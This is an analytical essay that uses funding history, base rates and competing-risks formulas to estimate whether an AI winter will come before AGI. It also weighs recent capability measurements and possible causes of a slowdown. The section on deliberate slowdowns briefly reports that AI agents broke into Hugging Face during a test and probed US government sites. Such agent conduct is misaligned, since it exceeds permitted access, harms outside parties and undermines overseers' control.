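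Universities kept teaching AI. In 1988, a task force on the computing curriculum named AI and robotics as one of nine core areas, and the 1991 model curriculum included the subject for all students. Haigh found no sign that courses disappeared or that established professors left in large numbers, although grants became scarcer and doctoral students and young researchers suffered. In South Korea, publications and funding rose in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

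The research that continued mattered more than the research that stopped. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 how to train neural networks with several layers, and by 1996 machines were using such networks to read handwritten cheques. Today's AI systems descend from that work. A winter can coincide with progress towards AGI, so forecasters should be careful about how many years of delay they add for one.

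### Booms that ended without a winter

Senator distinguishes three ways a boom can end. The first is disillusionment, which produces a winter. The second, which he calls realism, is a gradual fall in expectations to what the technology can do. The third is an explosion, in which the technology meets or exceeds expectations, as the internet eventually did. Investors can also abandon one part of AI while the rest keeps growing, as has happened recently.

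Self-driving cars are the clearest example. In 2016 Ford said it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in 2021, but in 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the self-driving company they had backed. General Motors said in 2017 that it would run driverless taxis in several cities by 2019, but its subsidiary Cruise only began charging passengers in San Francisco in June 2022. Cruise lost more than $10 billion in all. According to Huxiu, self-driving companies raised $11.1 billion in 2021 and $1.7 billion in 2023, in 2025 dollars. This 85% fall is deeper than any that historians have documented for AI as a whole. Funding then reached $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026.

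Investment also fell in other areas of AI. Business automation, which here includes software for repetitive office tasks, raised $5.1 billion in 2021 and an average of 86% less per year over the next two years. Investment in computer vision, the interpretation of images, fell by 67% after its peak in 2020, and investment in medical AI fell by 75% after 2021. Interest rates had risen and technology shares had fallen, so not all of these investors were cutting back because they doubted AI.

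Total private investment in AI fell far less, by 28% between 2021 and 2023, and by 2025 it was 2.4 times its 2021 level. Since 2013, it has never fallen by more than half in a single year. The study concludes that investors move money out of particular themes but seldom out of AI as a whole, and that the late 1980s were the only time when money and people left the field together.

### How far to trust the study of 914 companies

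The study comes from Dongcha Beating, a media account on the Chinese messaging service WeChat, and the business news site Huxiu republished it. There is no sign of peer review. The compilers gathered 1,742 funding rounds and valuations from 4,899 sources and converted the sums to 2025 dollars. However, several of their choices make the falls look larger.

The compilers selected companies that were important in each boom rather than drawing a random sample, using industry rankings, stock exchange listings, databases of failed companies and research reports. These sources probably cover the years when a theme was fashionable better than the years after, so the compilers may have missed some of the later, smaller funding rounds. They also measured the largest falls from each theme's best year, which makes a return to normal look like a crash when a few big deals account for that year's total.

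The rate of funding collapses also depends on how the compilers chose and divided the themes. In 14 of the 84 cases where they could compare a theme's funding with the previous year's, it had fallen by more than half. That is one case in six, but it is an unreliable estimate of the chance of a halving because the compilers chose themes that had boomed, and they would have found more halvings if they had divided AI more finely.

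The claim that total investment never halved doesn't depend on any of this, because it rests on Stanford's AI Index rather than the 914 companies. But the index's series begins in 2013, so it covers one downturn and no winter. It also counts only private investment, and total corporate investment came close to halving in 2022–23. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), private figures probably understate China's spending, since government funds there put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Spread evenly, that would be less than $8 billion a year, too little to change the result.

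The compilers collected 239 public promises with a target year and say that about 10% came true on time, but the 13 they count as on time are only 5% of 239. The 10% figure is correct only as a share of the 124 promises whose outcomes they list (13 on time, 5 late, 17 partly fulfilled and 89 unfulfilled), presumably because the rest were not yet due. Elon Musk made 78 of the 239 promises, so the collection is weak evidence about the typical researcher or company.

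Investors may not have simply moved from one theme to the next. The companies that build the most advanced general models raised only about $1.1 billion in 2022, when investment in self-driving cars and business automation was already falling, and $18 billion in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. Without a new theme then, the downturn might have lasted longer and looked more like a winter. The falls in single themes are good evidence that large parts of AI can slump on their own, even if the exact percentages are too high, but there is much less evidence that a new theme will always replace them.

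### The episodes side by side

| Episode | Who stopped paying | What set it off | Size of the fall | How long it lasted | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, from 1966 | US government agencies | ALPAC's report | Nearly all US funding | 10 to 20 years | Tools for translators |
| US laboratories, from about 1973 | DARPA | Laws on military research, disappointment with speech systems | Unknown | 6 to 10 years | Growth in AI societies, IBM's speech research |
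| British AI, from 1973 | Science Research Council | A wish to cut one laboratory, then Lighthill's report | Unknown | 10 years | Work at a few universities |
| Expert systems, from 1987 | Companies and DARPA | Cheaper workstations, costly upkeep, a new manager at DARPA | AAAI attendance fell 74%; money unknown | 6 to 25 years | Teaching, machine learning, AI in South Korea |
| Computer vision, from 2020 | Private investors | Unclear | 67% | Unclear | Founders who went on to start language-model companies |
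| Self-driving cars, from 2021 | Carmakers and private investors | Missed dates, dearer money | 85% | Under 5 years | A few survivors, chiefly Waymo |
| Business automation, from 2021 | Private investors | Dearer money | 86% | At least 2 years | Investment in general models |

Unmet promises are almost useless as a warning sign of a winter. They preceded nearly all of these episodes, which is why popular histories treat hype as the cause. But if only about one dated promise in ten comes true on time, people in AI are constantly missing deadlines, in good years as well as bad.

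The number of sources of money is more informative. Machine translation, the American laboratories and British AI each depended on one government or one agency, so a single decision could cut off most of their money. In the late 1980s AI had many corporate buyers, but they had bought the same kind of product and found the same faults in it. The investors who gave up on self-driving cars in 2022 could put their money into other kinds of AI.

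Several of the triggers came from outside AI, including a law about military influence on universities, a new generation of workstations and a rise in interest rates. The recovery of the early 1980s also had an outside cause. Britain and the United States both began spending heavily on AI again in 1983 because they feared Japan. If Japan had chosen a different industrial policy, the gap of the 1970s could have lasted several years longer. The lengths of past winters are therefore a poor guide to how long another would last.

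The period after 1987 was the only time governments, companies and the public all turned away from AI within a few years of one another. So there is one winter that nearly everyone accepts and one that depends on the definition, and any starting probability has to be based on those two cases.

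## Turning the record into a starting probability

The record of past winters gives a rate at which winters begin. Since AGI could come first, a starting probability also requires a rate for AGI and a way to compare the two rates.

### The yearly chance that a winter begins

The hazard rate is the yearly chance that a winter begins when none is under way. The simplest estimate divides the number of past winters by the number of years in which one could have begun. Popular histories count two winters in the 70 years since AI got its name at a Dartmouth College workshop in 1956, which gives 2 / 70, or about 0.029 a year.

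The 70 years include some in which a winter was already under way, so no new one could begin. Excluding 1974–1980 and 1987–1993 leaves 58 years and raises the hazard rate to 0.034. If the later winter lasted until 2000, only 51 years remain and the rate is 0.039. If there was no winter in the 1970s, there was one onset in 70 years, and the rate is 0.014.

A forecaster could also start counting in 1993, because AI now gets its money from different people for different products. No winter has begun in the 33 years since, which gives an estimated hazard of zero. But a gap of that length is weak evidence that winters have stopped. At a constant hazard w, the chance of no winter in t years is e^(−wt), which is nearly 40% for w = 0.029 and t = 33.

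### How little two winters can establish

Apart from the zero, these ways of counting change the hazard by less than a factor of three. Chance creates more uncertainty than that. If winters begin at random at a constant rate, a 95% confidence interval for two winters in 70 years runs from 0.0035 to 0.10 a year, a factor of 30. The chance of seeing two or more winters by now would be only one in 40 at the lower rate, as would the chance of seeing two or fewer at the higher rate. Twenty winters in 700 years would give the same estimate of 0.029 a year, but with a narrower interval, from 0.017 to 0.044.

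Forecasters with few past cases often use Laplace's rule of succession. After S successes in T trials, the rule puts the chance of success in the next trial at (S + 1) / (T + 2). Two winters in 70 one-year trials therefore give 3 / 72, or 4.2%, for next year. The rule works as if the forecaster had seen one extra success and one extra failure, so it never gives a probability of zero.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, point out that the answer depends on what the forecaster calls a trial. If the years since 1993 are 33 trials without a winter, the chance of another 33 quiet years is 51%. If they are one long trial, it is 67%. Sevilla and Erdil avoid this by treating the hazard itself as unknown and starting from an assumption that favours no unit of time (a prior density proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the hazard). Averaging over the hazards that remain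 plausible after S events in T years gives

P(no event in the next t years) = (1 + t/T)^−(S + 1).

The 1 added to S is an imaginary extra event. Without it, the formula would give zero probability to anything that had never happened. For two winters in 70 years, the formula gives a 22% chance that another begins within six years, compared with 16% from a constant hazard of 0.029 per year.

The imaginary event has the most influence when the record is short. With the 33 quiet years since 1993, the formula gives a 15% chance of a winter within six years. A forecaster who starts in 2013, with Stanford's investment series, has the shortest record, 13 quiet years, and gets the highest probability, 32%.

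Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that their rule is as aggressive as Laplace's. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, an online essay, explains that Laplace's rule gives an event a 50% chance of happening in the first trial, which is far too high for most things that have never happened. The essay recommends replacing the 50% with a figure from comparable events and, where no start date is clearly right, averaging the results from several. Start dates of 1956, 1993 and 2013 give an average of 23%, but this is the chance of a winter within six years, whether or not AGI arrives in that time.

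### The race between a winter and AGI

Call the winter hazard w and the AGI hazard a, and suppose for now that both are constant and that neither event affects the other. In a very short time dt, the chance that a winter begins is w dt and the chance that AGI arrives is a dt. The chance of both is small enough to ignore. If one of them does happen in that time, the probability that it is the winter is w dt / (w dt + a dt), and the dt cancels. With constant hazards, this fraction is the same whenever the first event comes, so

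P(winter first) = w / (w + a).

The textbook section *Multiple Independent Poisson Processes* gives the general result that the chance of one type of event coming first is its share of the combined rate. Only the ratio of the hazards matters, so doubling both would bring the first event forward without changing the chance that it is of either type.

Forecasts of AGI usually come as median dates. If the median is m years away, then e^(−am) = 1/2, so a = 0.693 / m (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). A median six years away means a = 0.116, and one 24 years away means a = 0.029. These two medians are illustrative, although published forecasts differ by about as much. With w = 0.029, the chance that a winter comes first is

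0.029 / (0.029 + 0.116) = 20% if AGI has a median six years away, and

0.029 / (0.029 + 0.029) = 50% if it has a median 24 years away.

The second answer is a half because a winter hazard of 0.029 also means a median wait of 24 years.

| How the winter hazard was estimated | Winter hazard per year | Winter first, AGI median 6 years away | Winter first, AGI median 24 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
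| Two onsets in 70 years | 0.029 | 20% | 50% |
| Two onsets, leaving out winter years up to 1993 | 0.034 | 23% | 54% |
| Two onsets, leaving out winter years up to 2000 | 0.039 | 25% | 58% |
| One onset in 70 years | 0.014 | 11% | 33% |
| Bottom of the 95% interval | 0.0035 | 3% | 11% |
| Top of the 95% interval | 0.10 | 47% | 78% |

Reasonable ways of counting the winters thus give probabilities from 11% to 58%. The date of AGI accounts for more of that range than the history does. Moving the median date for AGI from six years away to 24 adds 30 points in the top row, whereas deciding there was no winter in the 1970s subtracts 9 or 17 points. Forecasters should probably spend most of their time on this question estimating when AGI will arrive.

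We could also estimate the AGI hazard from the record. Sevilla and Erdil's rule adds one imaginary event to each count. Nobody has built AGI in 70 years, so AGI has one event, and winters, with two real ones, have three. The chance that a winter comes first is then three in four. This is close to the 70% that the reader gave in 2020, but it doesn't depend on what AI systems can do. The rule lowers the chance of AGI after every year without it, whereas better technology presumably raises that chance each year, as a commenter on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objected.

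Some questions close on a fixed date. The chance that a winter comes first and begins within t years is

w / (w + a) × (1 − e^(−(w + a)t)).

*Target Trial Emulation Using Hospital-Based Observational Data* uses the same formula for COVID-19 patients, who could die in hospital or go home within 60 days. For the model question, which stays open for 74 years, the time limit lowers the 50% to 49% and leaves the 20% unchanged. The limit would matter a great deal if the question stayed open for only a few years.

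### Turning published forecasts into hazards

A forecast that an event has probability p within t years implies a constant hazard of −ln(1 − p) / t. The researcher who gave a 5% chance in March 2023 that AI investment would halve by 2030 was looking about 6.75 years ahead, which implies a hazard of 0.0076 a year, roughly a quarter of the rate in the record. The race formula then gives a 6% chance that a winter comes first if AGI's median arrival date is six years away, and 21% if it is 24 years away.

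These two figures assume that the hazard stays the same after 2030, which the researcher never claimed. Part of the researcher's case was about the near future, such as the expectation that chatbots would be profitable within a year or two. The commenter who gave the same halving a probability of more than 30% disagreed with the researcher much more than the two percentages suggest. If both had the same period in mind, the commenter's hazard was at least 0.053, seven times the researcher's, and the race formula gives at least 31% and 65%.

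The 2019 forecast in *Another AI winter* covered about five years. Its 10% chance of a clear decline implies a hazard of 0.021 a year, which puts the chance of a winter before AGI at 15% with the nearer AGI date and 42% with the later one. If every ambiguous case also counted, the hazard would be 0.18 and the chances would be 61% and 86%. The second pair overstates the chance of a winter, because the post asked only whether AI would decline, and many declines are too small to be winters.

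The formula also works in reverse. Rearranging it gives

P / (1 − P) = w / a,

so the odds that a winter comes first are simply the winter hazard divided by the AGI hazard. The 70% from 2020 is odds of 7 to 3, which implies a winter hazard 2.3 times the AGI hazard. If the reader had taken 0.029 from the record, their AGI hazard would have been 0.012, with a median in the late 2070s. If they had instead expected AGI in about 20 years, they would have needed a winter hazard of 0.081, or an even chance of a winter within nine years. Either view was tenable in 2020. Someone who gives 70% in late 2026 and puts the median for AGI six years away must believe there is an even chance of a winter within about two and a half years.

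Evidence that doubles the winter hazard also doubles the odds that a winter comes first, and so does evidence that halves the AGI hazard.

### Hazards that change

Neither hazard is likely to be constant. Investors can't pull much money out of AI until they have put much in, so the risk of a winter is presumably higher late in a boom than just after a slump. The kind of downturn may change too. *Another AI winter* argues that companies learn from their mistakes faster than universities do, and therefore expects future booms and busts to be shorter and to stay closer to the long-term trend. If so, downturns could become more frequent, but fewer of them would be deep enough to count as winters.

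How much this matters depends again on the date of AGI. If w = 0.029 and the median date for AGI is six years away, 58% of the winters that come before AGI begin within the next six years. If the median is 24 years away, only 29% do. The sooner a forecaster expects AGI, the more weight they should give to the present condition of the technology and its funding, relative to an average over 70 years.

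### AGI dates that already allow for a winter

Once AGI arrives, another winter can no longer come before it, but AGI could still arrive after a winter. Medical statisticians call such pairs of events semi-competing risks. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* gives the example of serious infection and death after cancer treatment, where death rules out a later infection but a patient can still die after an infection.

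Such cases need three hazards instead of two. *Fitting a shared frailty illness-death model to left-truncated semi-competing risks data* uses one for developing dementia, one for dying without it, and one for dying after a diagnosis. The equivalents here are a winter, AGI without a winter, and AGI after a winter has begun. In the race formula, *a* should be the hazard of AGI without a winter. A published median date for AGI also includes cases where a winter delays AGI, which makes the median later. Using it in the formula therefore makes *a* too low and the chance of a winter first too high.

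The error is probably modest. Suppose, for illustration, that a winter permanently halves the AGI hazard and that the published medians fully allow for this. A median 24 years away then implies a hazard without a winter of 0.034 a year instead of 0.029, which lowers the probability of a winter before AGI from 50% to 46%. With a median six years away, it falls from 20% to 19%.

### Slow progress affects both hazards

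Assuming that a winter and AGI are independent distorts the estimate more. *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions* cautions that independence between competing events is often unreasonable. It is doubtful here because slow progress would both disappoint investors and delay AGI. Statisticians can model a hidden common cause with a variable called frailty, as *An Overview and Recent Developments in the Analysis of Multistate Processes* describes for illness and death. A frail patient is more likely both to fall ill and to die. With AI, the hidden factor would instead raise the hazard of a winter and lower the hazard of AGI.

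A forecaster can do roughly the same thing by imagining two or more worlds, applying the race formula in each, and averaging the answers. Suppose there is a 60% chance that progress stays fast, in which case a winter has a 5% chance of coming first, and a 40% chance that it slows, in which case a winter has a 50% chance. All four numbers are illustrative. The forecast is

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 50% = 23%.

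The forecast should average the probabilities, not the hazards. A median of four years to AGI and a winter hazard of 0.009 would give the 5%, and a median of 24 years and a winter hazard of 0.029 would give the 50%. Averaging the hazards with the same 60–40 weights gives a winter hazard of 0.017 and an AGI hazard of 0.116, the same as for a single world with a median of six years. The race formula then gives only 13%, which is too low because fast progress accounts for most of the average AGI hazard, while most winters happen when progress is slow.

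In this example, 20 of the 23 percentage points come from the slow world, so the forecaster should concentrate on how likely that world is. Moving ten points of probability from the fast world to the slow one adds 4.5 points to the forecast. If three years pass with neither a winter nor AGI, the slow world becomes more likely, because AGI would often have arrived by then in the fast one. The slow world's probability rises from 40% to 49%, which raises the forecast from 23% to 27%, even though the hazards of a winter and of AGI have stayed the same within each world.

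### If AGI never comes

Any constant AGI hazard above zero makes AGI certain to arrive eventually. Laplace's rule has a similar flaw, because it assigns zero probability to an event never happening, however long it has failed to happen so far. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* discusses an alternative that leaves some probability for a pattern to hold forever. Forecasters who think AGI may be impossible, or that governments may ban it permanently, can get the same effect by adding a third possible world in which AGI never arrives.

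That world affects the forecast more than its weight suggests, because no AGI arrives there to preempt a winter. At a rate of 0.029 a year, the chance that a winter begins there within the model question's 74 years is 88%. The skilled forecasters in the 2022 tournament left roughly a 25% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2100. Giving the third world that weight, and splitting the remaining 75% between the other two in the same proportions as before, raises the forecast from 23% to 39%. If the question had no closing date, a winter in the third world would be certain eventually, and the forecast would be 42%.

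## Adjusting for what could halt technical progress

In the example with a fast world and a slow one, most of the 23% chance of a winter before AGI came from the slow world. News about the technology can therefore change the forecast considerably, even though a slowdown is not itself a winter.

### A case for a winter in 2023, and the reply

In 2023 William Eden argued in a Twitter thread that another AI winter was coming. He thought AI systems were too unreliable and too hard to understand. Most valuable work, he argued, needs a system that is right 99.9% or 99.99% of the time, which is far harder to build than one that is right 99% of the time. He thought this was why self-driving cars had seemed close for over a decade without arriving. He also expected little further improvement, because chips were no longer getting cheaper at the old rate and the world would probably get at most 100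 times more computing power for AI. He doubted that AI would be profitable, since a ChatGPT answer cost perhaps three to five times as much as a Google search.

The governance researcher who gave a 5% chance of a winter by 2030 replied to Eden that people judge AI's reliability by the hardest things it can do, where it often fails, and take for granted the older tasks it now does well. In 2021 GPT-3 correctly sorted a list of ten single-digit numbers in at most 2 of 50 attempts. In 2023 ChatGPT succeeded in all five of the researcher's attempts with one such list, and it sorted four of five lists correctly when given them all at once. This is a large improvement, though the sample is tiny.

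For hardware, the researcher relied on two trends. The computing power a dollar buys was doubling every 1.5 to 3.1 years, and spending on the largest training runs was doubling every 6 to 10 months. Together, these trends double the computing power of the largest run every 4.5 to 8 months. A hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, so the largest runs would reach it between late 2025 and mid-2027.

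Eden's limit applied to the total number of AI chips in the world, which grows more slowly than the number used in the largest training run, so the limit may still hold. But he also said that unless someone found a new approach, the current one looked "played out". Models have improved greatly since. His defenders could answer that much of this improvement came from a new approach, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed.

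The researcher's projection assumed that spending on a training run would stop growing at $10 billion. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) cites a report that the Claude 5.5 family of models cost Anthropic that much to develop. The sum covers several models, but it suggests that spending on a single run is no longer far from the assumed limit. If spending leveled off there, the computing power used in the largest runs would grow only as fast as chips improve, by 25% to 60% a year instead of three- to sixfold. Spending could therefore stall first and slow technical progress afterwards.

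Eden was closer to the truth about profits than the researcher, who expected chatbots to make money within a year or two. In 2026 the companies that build them were still either barely profitable or losing a lot of money, depending on the accounting.

### Success half the time and success nearly always

The most widely used measure of what AI can do on its own comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds on half of its attempts. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from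 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

Half the time is not good enough for most jobs. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If its 50% horizon is h, its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), and the longest task it completes with probability p is

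h × log₂(1/p).

METR's data imply that horizons double about every four months. At that pace, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would compare with later models as follows.

| Success rate required | Longest task now | Months until models do 16-hour tasks this reliably |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 0 |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 7 |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 24 |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 38 |

Each extra nine of reliability cuts the task length by a factor of ten, which supports Eden. But a factor of ten is only 3.3 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the recent rate, so the argument over reliability is about whether the doublings will continue. The table may also overstate the models' abilities. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a measured 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, while the formula predicts at least 5.2 hours.

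Naam's main evidence is internal data that OpenAI and Google have published on how often their models succeed at real research tasks of different lengths. He finds that Google's models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes, and OpenAI's on tasks of about 16 minutes, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. The gap at OpenAI also widened between June and October 2026.

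A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so workplace horizons would trail benchmark horizons by about 20 months if both grow equally fast. Part of the gap comes from how tasks are timed. METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster, so the same job is recorded as shorter inside a company. A full tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times. Researchers may also give better models harder work of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. Still, four months of slow growth on real work is the best published evidence for a stall, and it concerns the kind of work that customers pay for.

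### Signs of a slowdown in the measurements

The broad measures had not slowed by autumn 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. According to Naam, about five points correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon, so at that rate the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. This agrees well with METR's four months, though partly because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had measured.

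Scores have risen faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best score of 0.5% for a leading model in March 2026 and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% when it ran inside software with memory features that OpenAI had designed. A model's score can therefore depend as much on the software around it as on the model.

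Re-analyses of METR's data support the trend in time horizons more than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's most skilled testers did the hardest tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

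Equal doublings may not be equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks which take people between two and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects more broadly that no existing scale of AI capability has equal steps like those on a thermometer, so no chart can settle whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling. Forecasters can avoid some of this difficulty by asking what AI does that it didn't do before, instead of how many points it has gained.

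In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a result about prime numbers. Human experts had worked through the proof by the time Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reported that two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day.

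They could do so because Alpöge had written the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* describes how the checkers compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the statement matched Riemann's, and looked for hidden assumptions. Alpöge admits he does not yet understand all of the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, requires publication and at least two years of scrutiny. An error now seems very unlikely, since several checking programs would all have to share it.

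The proof is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI progress has stopped, but it is weaker evidence about AI in general. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that this ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that the same models would struggle to plan a wedding. Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, had also drafted a 900-page proof, which others are still checking. If it holds, the problem was closer to human reach than it seemed.

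On the day of Alpöge's announcement, METR addressed the same doubt in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Progress has been very fast on work that a computer can check and much slower on work that needs judgement. A winter would become more likely if buyers had paid for AI to do the second kind of work because of its progress on the first, much as the buyers of expert systems had.

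### AI that speeds up its own development

Progress could accelerate if AI does more of the research. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out whether this was happening. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises their conclusions. On the company's own index, capabilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about this figure. It saw no obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress within 12 months, but had little confidence in this because it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the visit.

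Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR considered most useful, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says this included the analysis of bottlenecks. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending explains much of the acceleration. If they are right, that part of the acceleration would end when spending stopped growing.

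Even so, the study changed many minds. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who now expects an explosive acceleration in 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of AI that fully automates AI research by the end of 2027 somewhat below 50%. A forecaster whose median forecast for AGI is two years away, and who keeps the historical winter hazard of 0.029 a year, would put the chance that a winter comes first at 8%.

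### Limits on scaling, data and power

Many researchers doubt that current methods will lead to AGI. In a 2025 survey by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long held this view. In September 2026, the French outlet Alliancy reported that he considered language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

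Neither claim implies that AI will stop improving. Companies might sell improving language models for decades without reaching AGI, which would leave more years in which a winter could begin. LeCun's view therefore lowers the AGI hazard but doesn't necessarily raise the winter hazard. The survey is also older than most of the evidence above. Its question was about scaling current approaches, but companies have been changing their approaches as they scale.

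Progress may also slow because companies cannot keep scaling up reinforcement learning so quickly. *METR Time Horizons*, written early in 2026, found that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Companies could scale up reinforcement learning very quickly because it had used so little of their computing power. Once it takes a sizeable share, it can grow only as fast as total computing power. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who has written a series of essays on AI and computing power, expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027. Benchmarks showed no clear slowdown in 2026, but neither forecast has failed yet, because both allow for one in 2027.

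The governance researcher considered a shortage of training data one of the likelier causes of a winter. By one estimate, high-quality text would run out in about 2024. Progress didn't stall then, partly because reinforcement learning lets models learn from feedback that nobody has to write, such as whether a program runs or a proof checks. This feedback is scarce where success is slow to appear or hard to define, as in choosing a research direction. The data problem is therefore now a shortage of feedback rather than text, which might explain why models still do badly on METR's tests of judgement.

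Electricity and chips are physical limits on AI progress. By May 2026, Fortune was reporting that nearly 50,000 residents near Lake Tahoe had to find a new source of power because their supplier intended to redirect lines to data centres. NDTV Profit's *The AI Trade is Done* (2026) lists an electricity shortage among the reasons to expect a bad 2027 for Western AI companies. But such a shortage delays growth, and companies that can't get enough power still want to buy it. It would cause an AI winter only if investors lost patience during the delay, or if chips bought on credit sat idle long enough to bankrupt their owners.

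### The false alarm of autumn 2025

The evidence for a stall looked stronger a year earlier. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many users, and a study from MIT claimed that 95% of organisations saw no measurable return on AI. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025) attributed increased talk of bubbles and winters to these two events. In *We're not in an 'AI winter'*, Goldman (2025) found that customers were more sceptical and wrote that hopes of AGI by 2027 were fading. An analyst at Forrester told her that companies were adjusting to what the technology could do rather than withdrawing.

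The analyst was right, at least for the following year. Around the time Goldman's article appeared, Anthropic's models began the acceleration that METR later measured. One disappointing model therefore seems to be poor evidence of a stall, because companies release new ones every few months and the next may be much better. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might prove a financial dud. He concedes that high valuations lasted far longer than he expected, though his complaint that the systems are unreliable has proved more accurate than his timing.

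### Slowing down on purpose

AI companies could also halt progress themselves. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In September, it paused the training of its latest models after agents probed US government sites, according to the Associated Press, and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters. By late November, according to *AI #196*, OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, so these pauses seem to have lasted weeks rather than years.

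Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for something longer-lasting in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination across the industry, then cooperation between governments. The first step has begun. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic is giving six METR staff nearly the same access as employees. OpenAI has suggested that companies could coordinate by publishing how well their models predict text. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, goes further and wants a pause until safety work catches up. METR's figures show that none of this had slowed Anthropic by October.

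Local opposition has had mixed results. Goldman reported in 2026 that a Michigan farm town voted down a giant data centre for OpenAI and Oracle, but construction began weeks later. Even when a town blocks a project, the developer can usually build elsewhere, so local limits are likely to raise costs and cause delays before they reduce total investment.

A deliberate pause with funding intact does not count as an AI winter under the model question. But a long pause would make a winter more likely, partly because it would delay AGI and leave more time for a winter to come first. If a pause stops progress towards AGI for three years and the yearly chance of a winter in each world stays the same, the forecast rises from 23% to 26%. If investors instead lose patience and the hazard rises to 0.10 a year during the pause, the forecast rises to 43%. The effect of a pause therefore depends mainly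 on whether companies can keep making money from their existing models.

The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, argues that AI companies will stop releasing their most capable models because users could, for example, break the codes that protect computer networks. The companies might then earn less from their models. Research would continue in private, but the public would see little improvement. Interest might fall, and people might start talking about a winter even as AGI came closer.

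### Shocks from outside

Eden and his critic agreed that a war over Taiwan could end the boom. The Week's *The AI bubble* reports that Nvidia designs about 80% of AI chips and that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes them. A blockade would leave AI companies with money but few chips to buy. Investment could halve for two years, which would count as a winter under the model question, even if interest in AI remained high and governments rushed to build factories at home. Someone who defines a winter by what people call it would probably not count this one. But the war would also delay AGI, leaving more time for a winter to come first, so the risk of war raises the forecast even by that definition.

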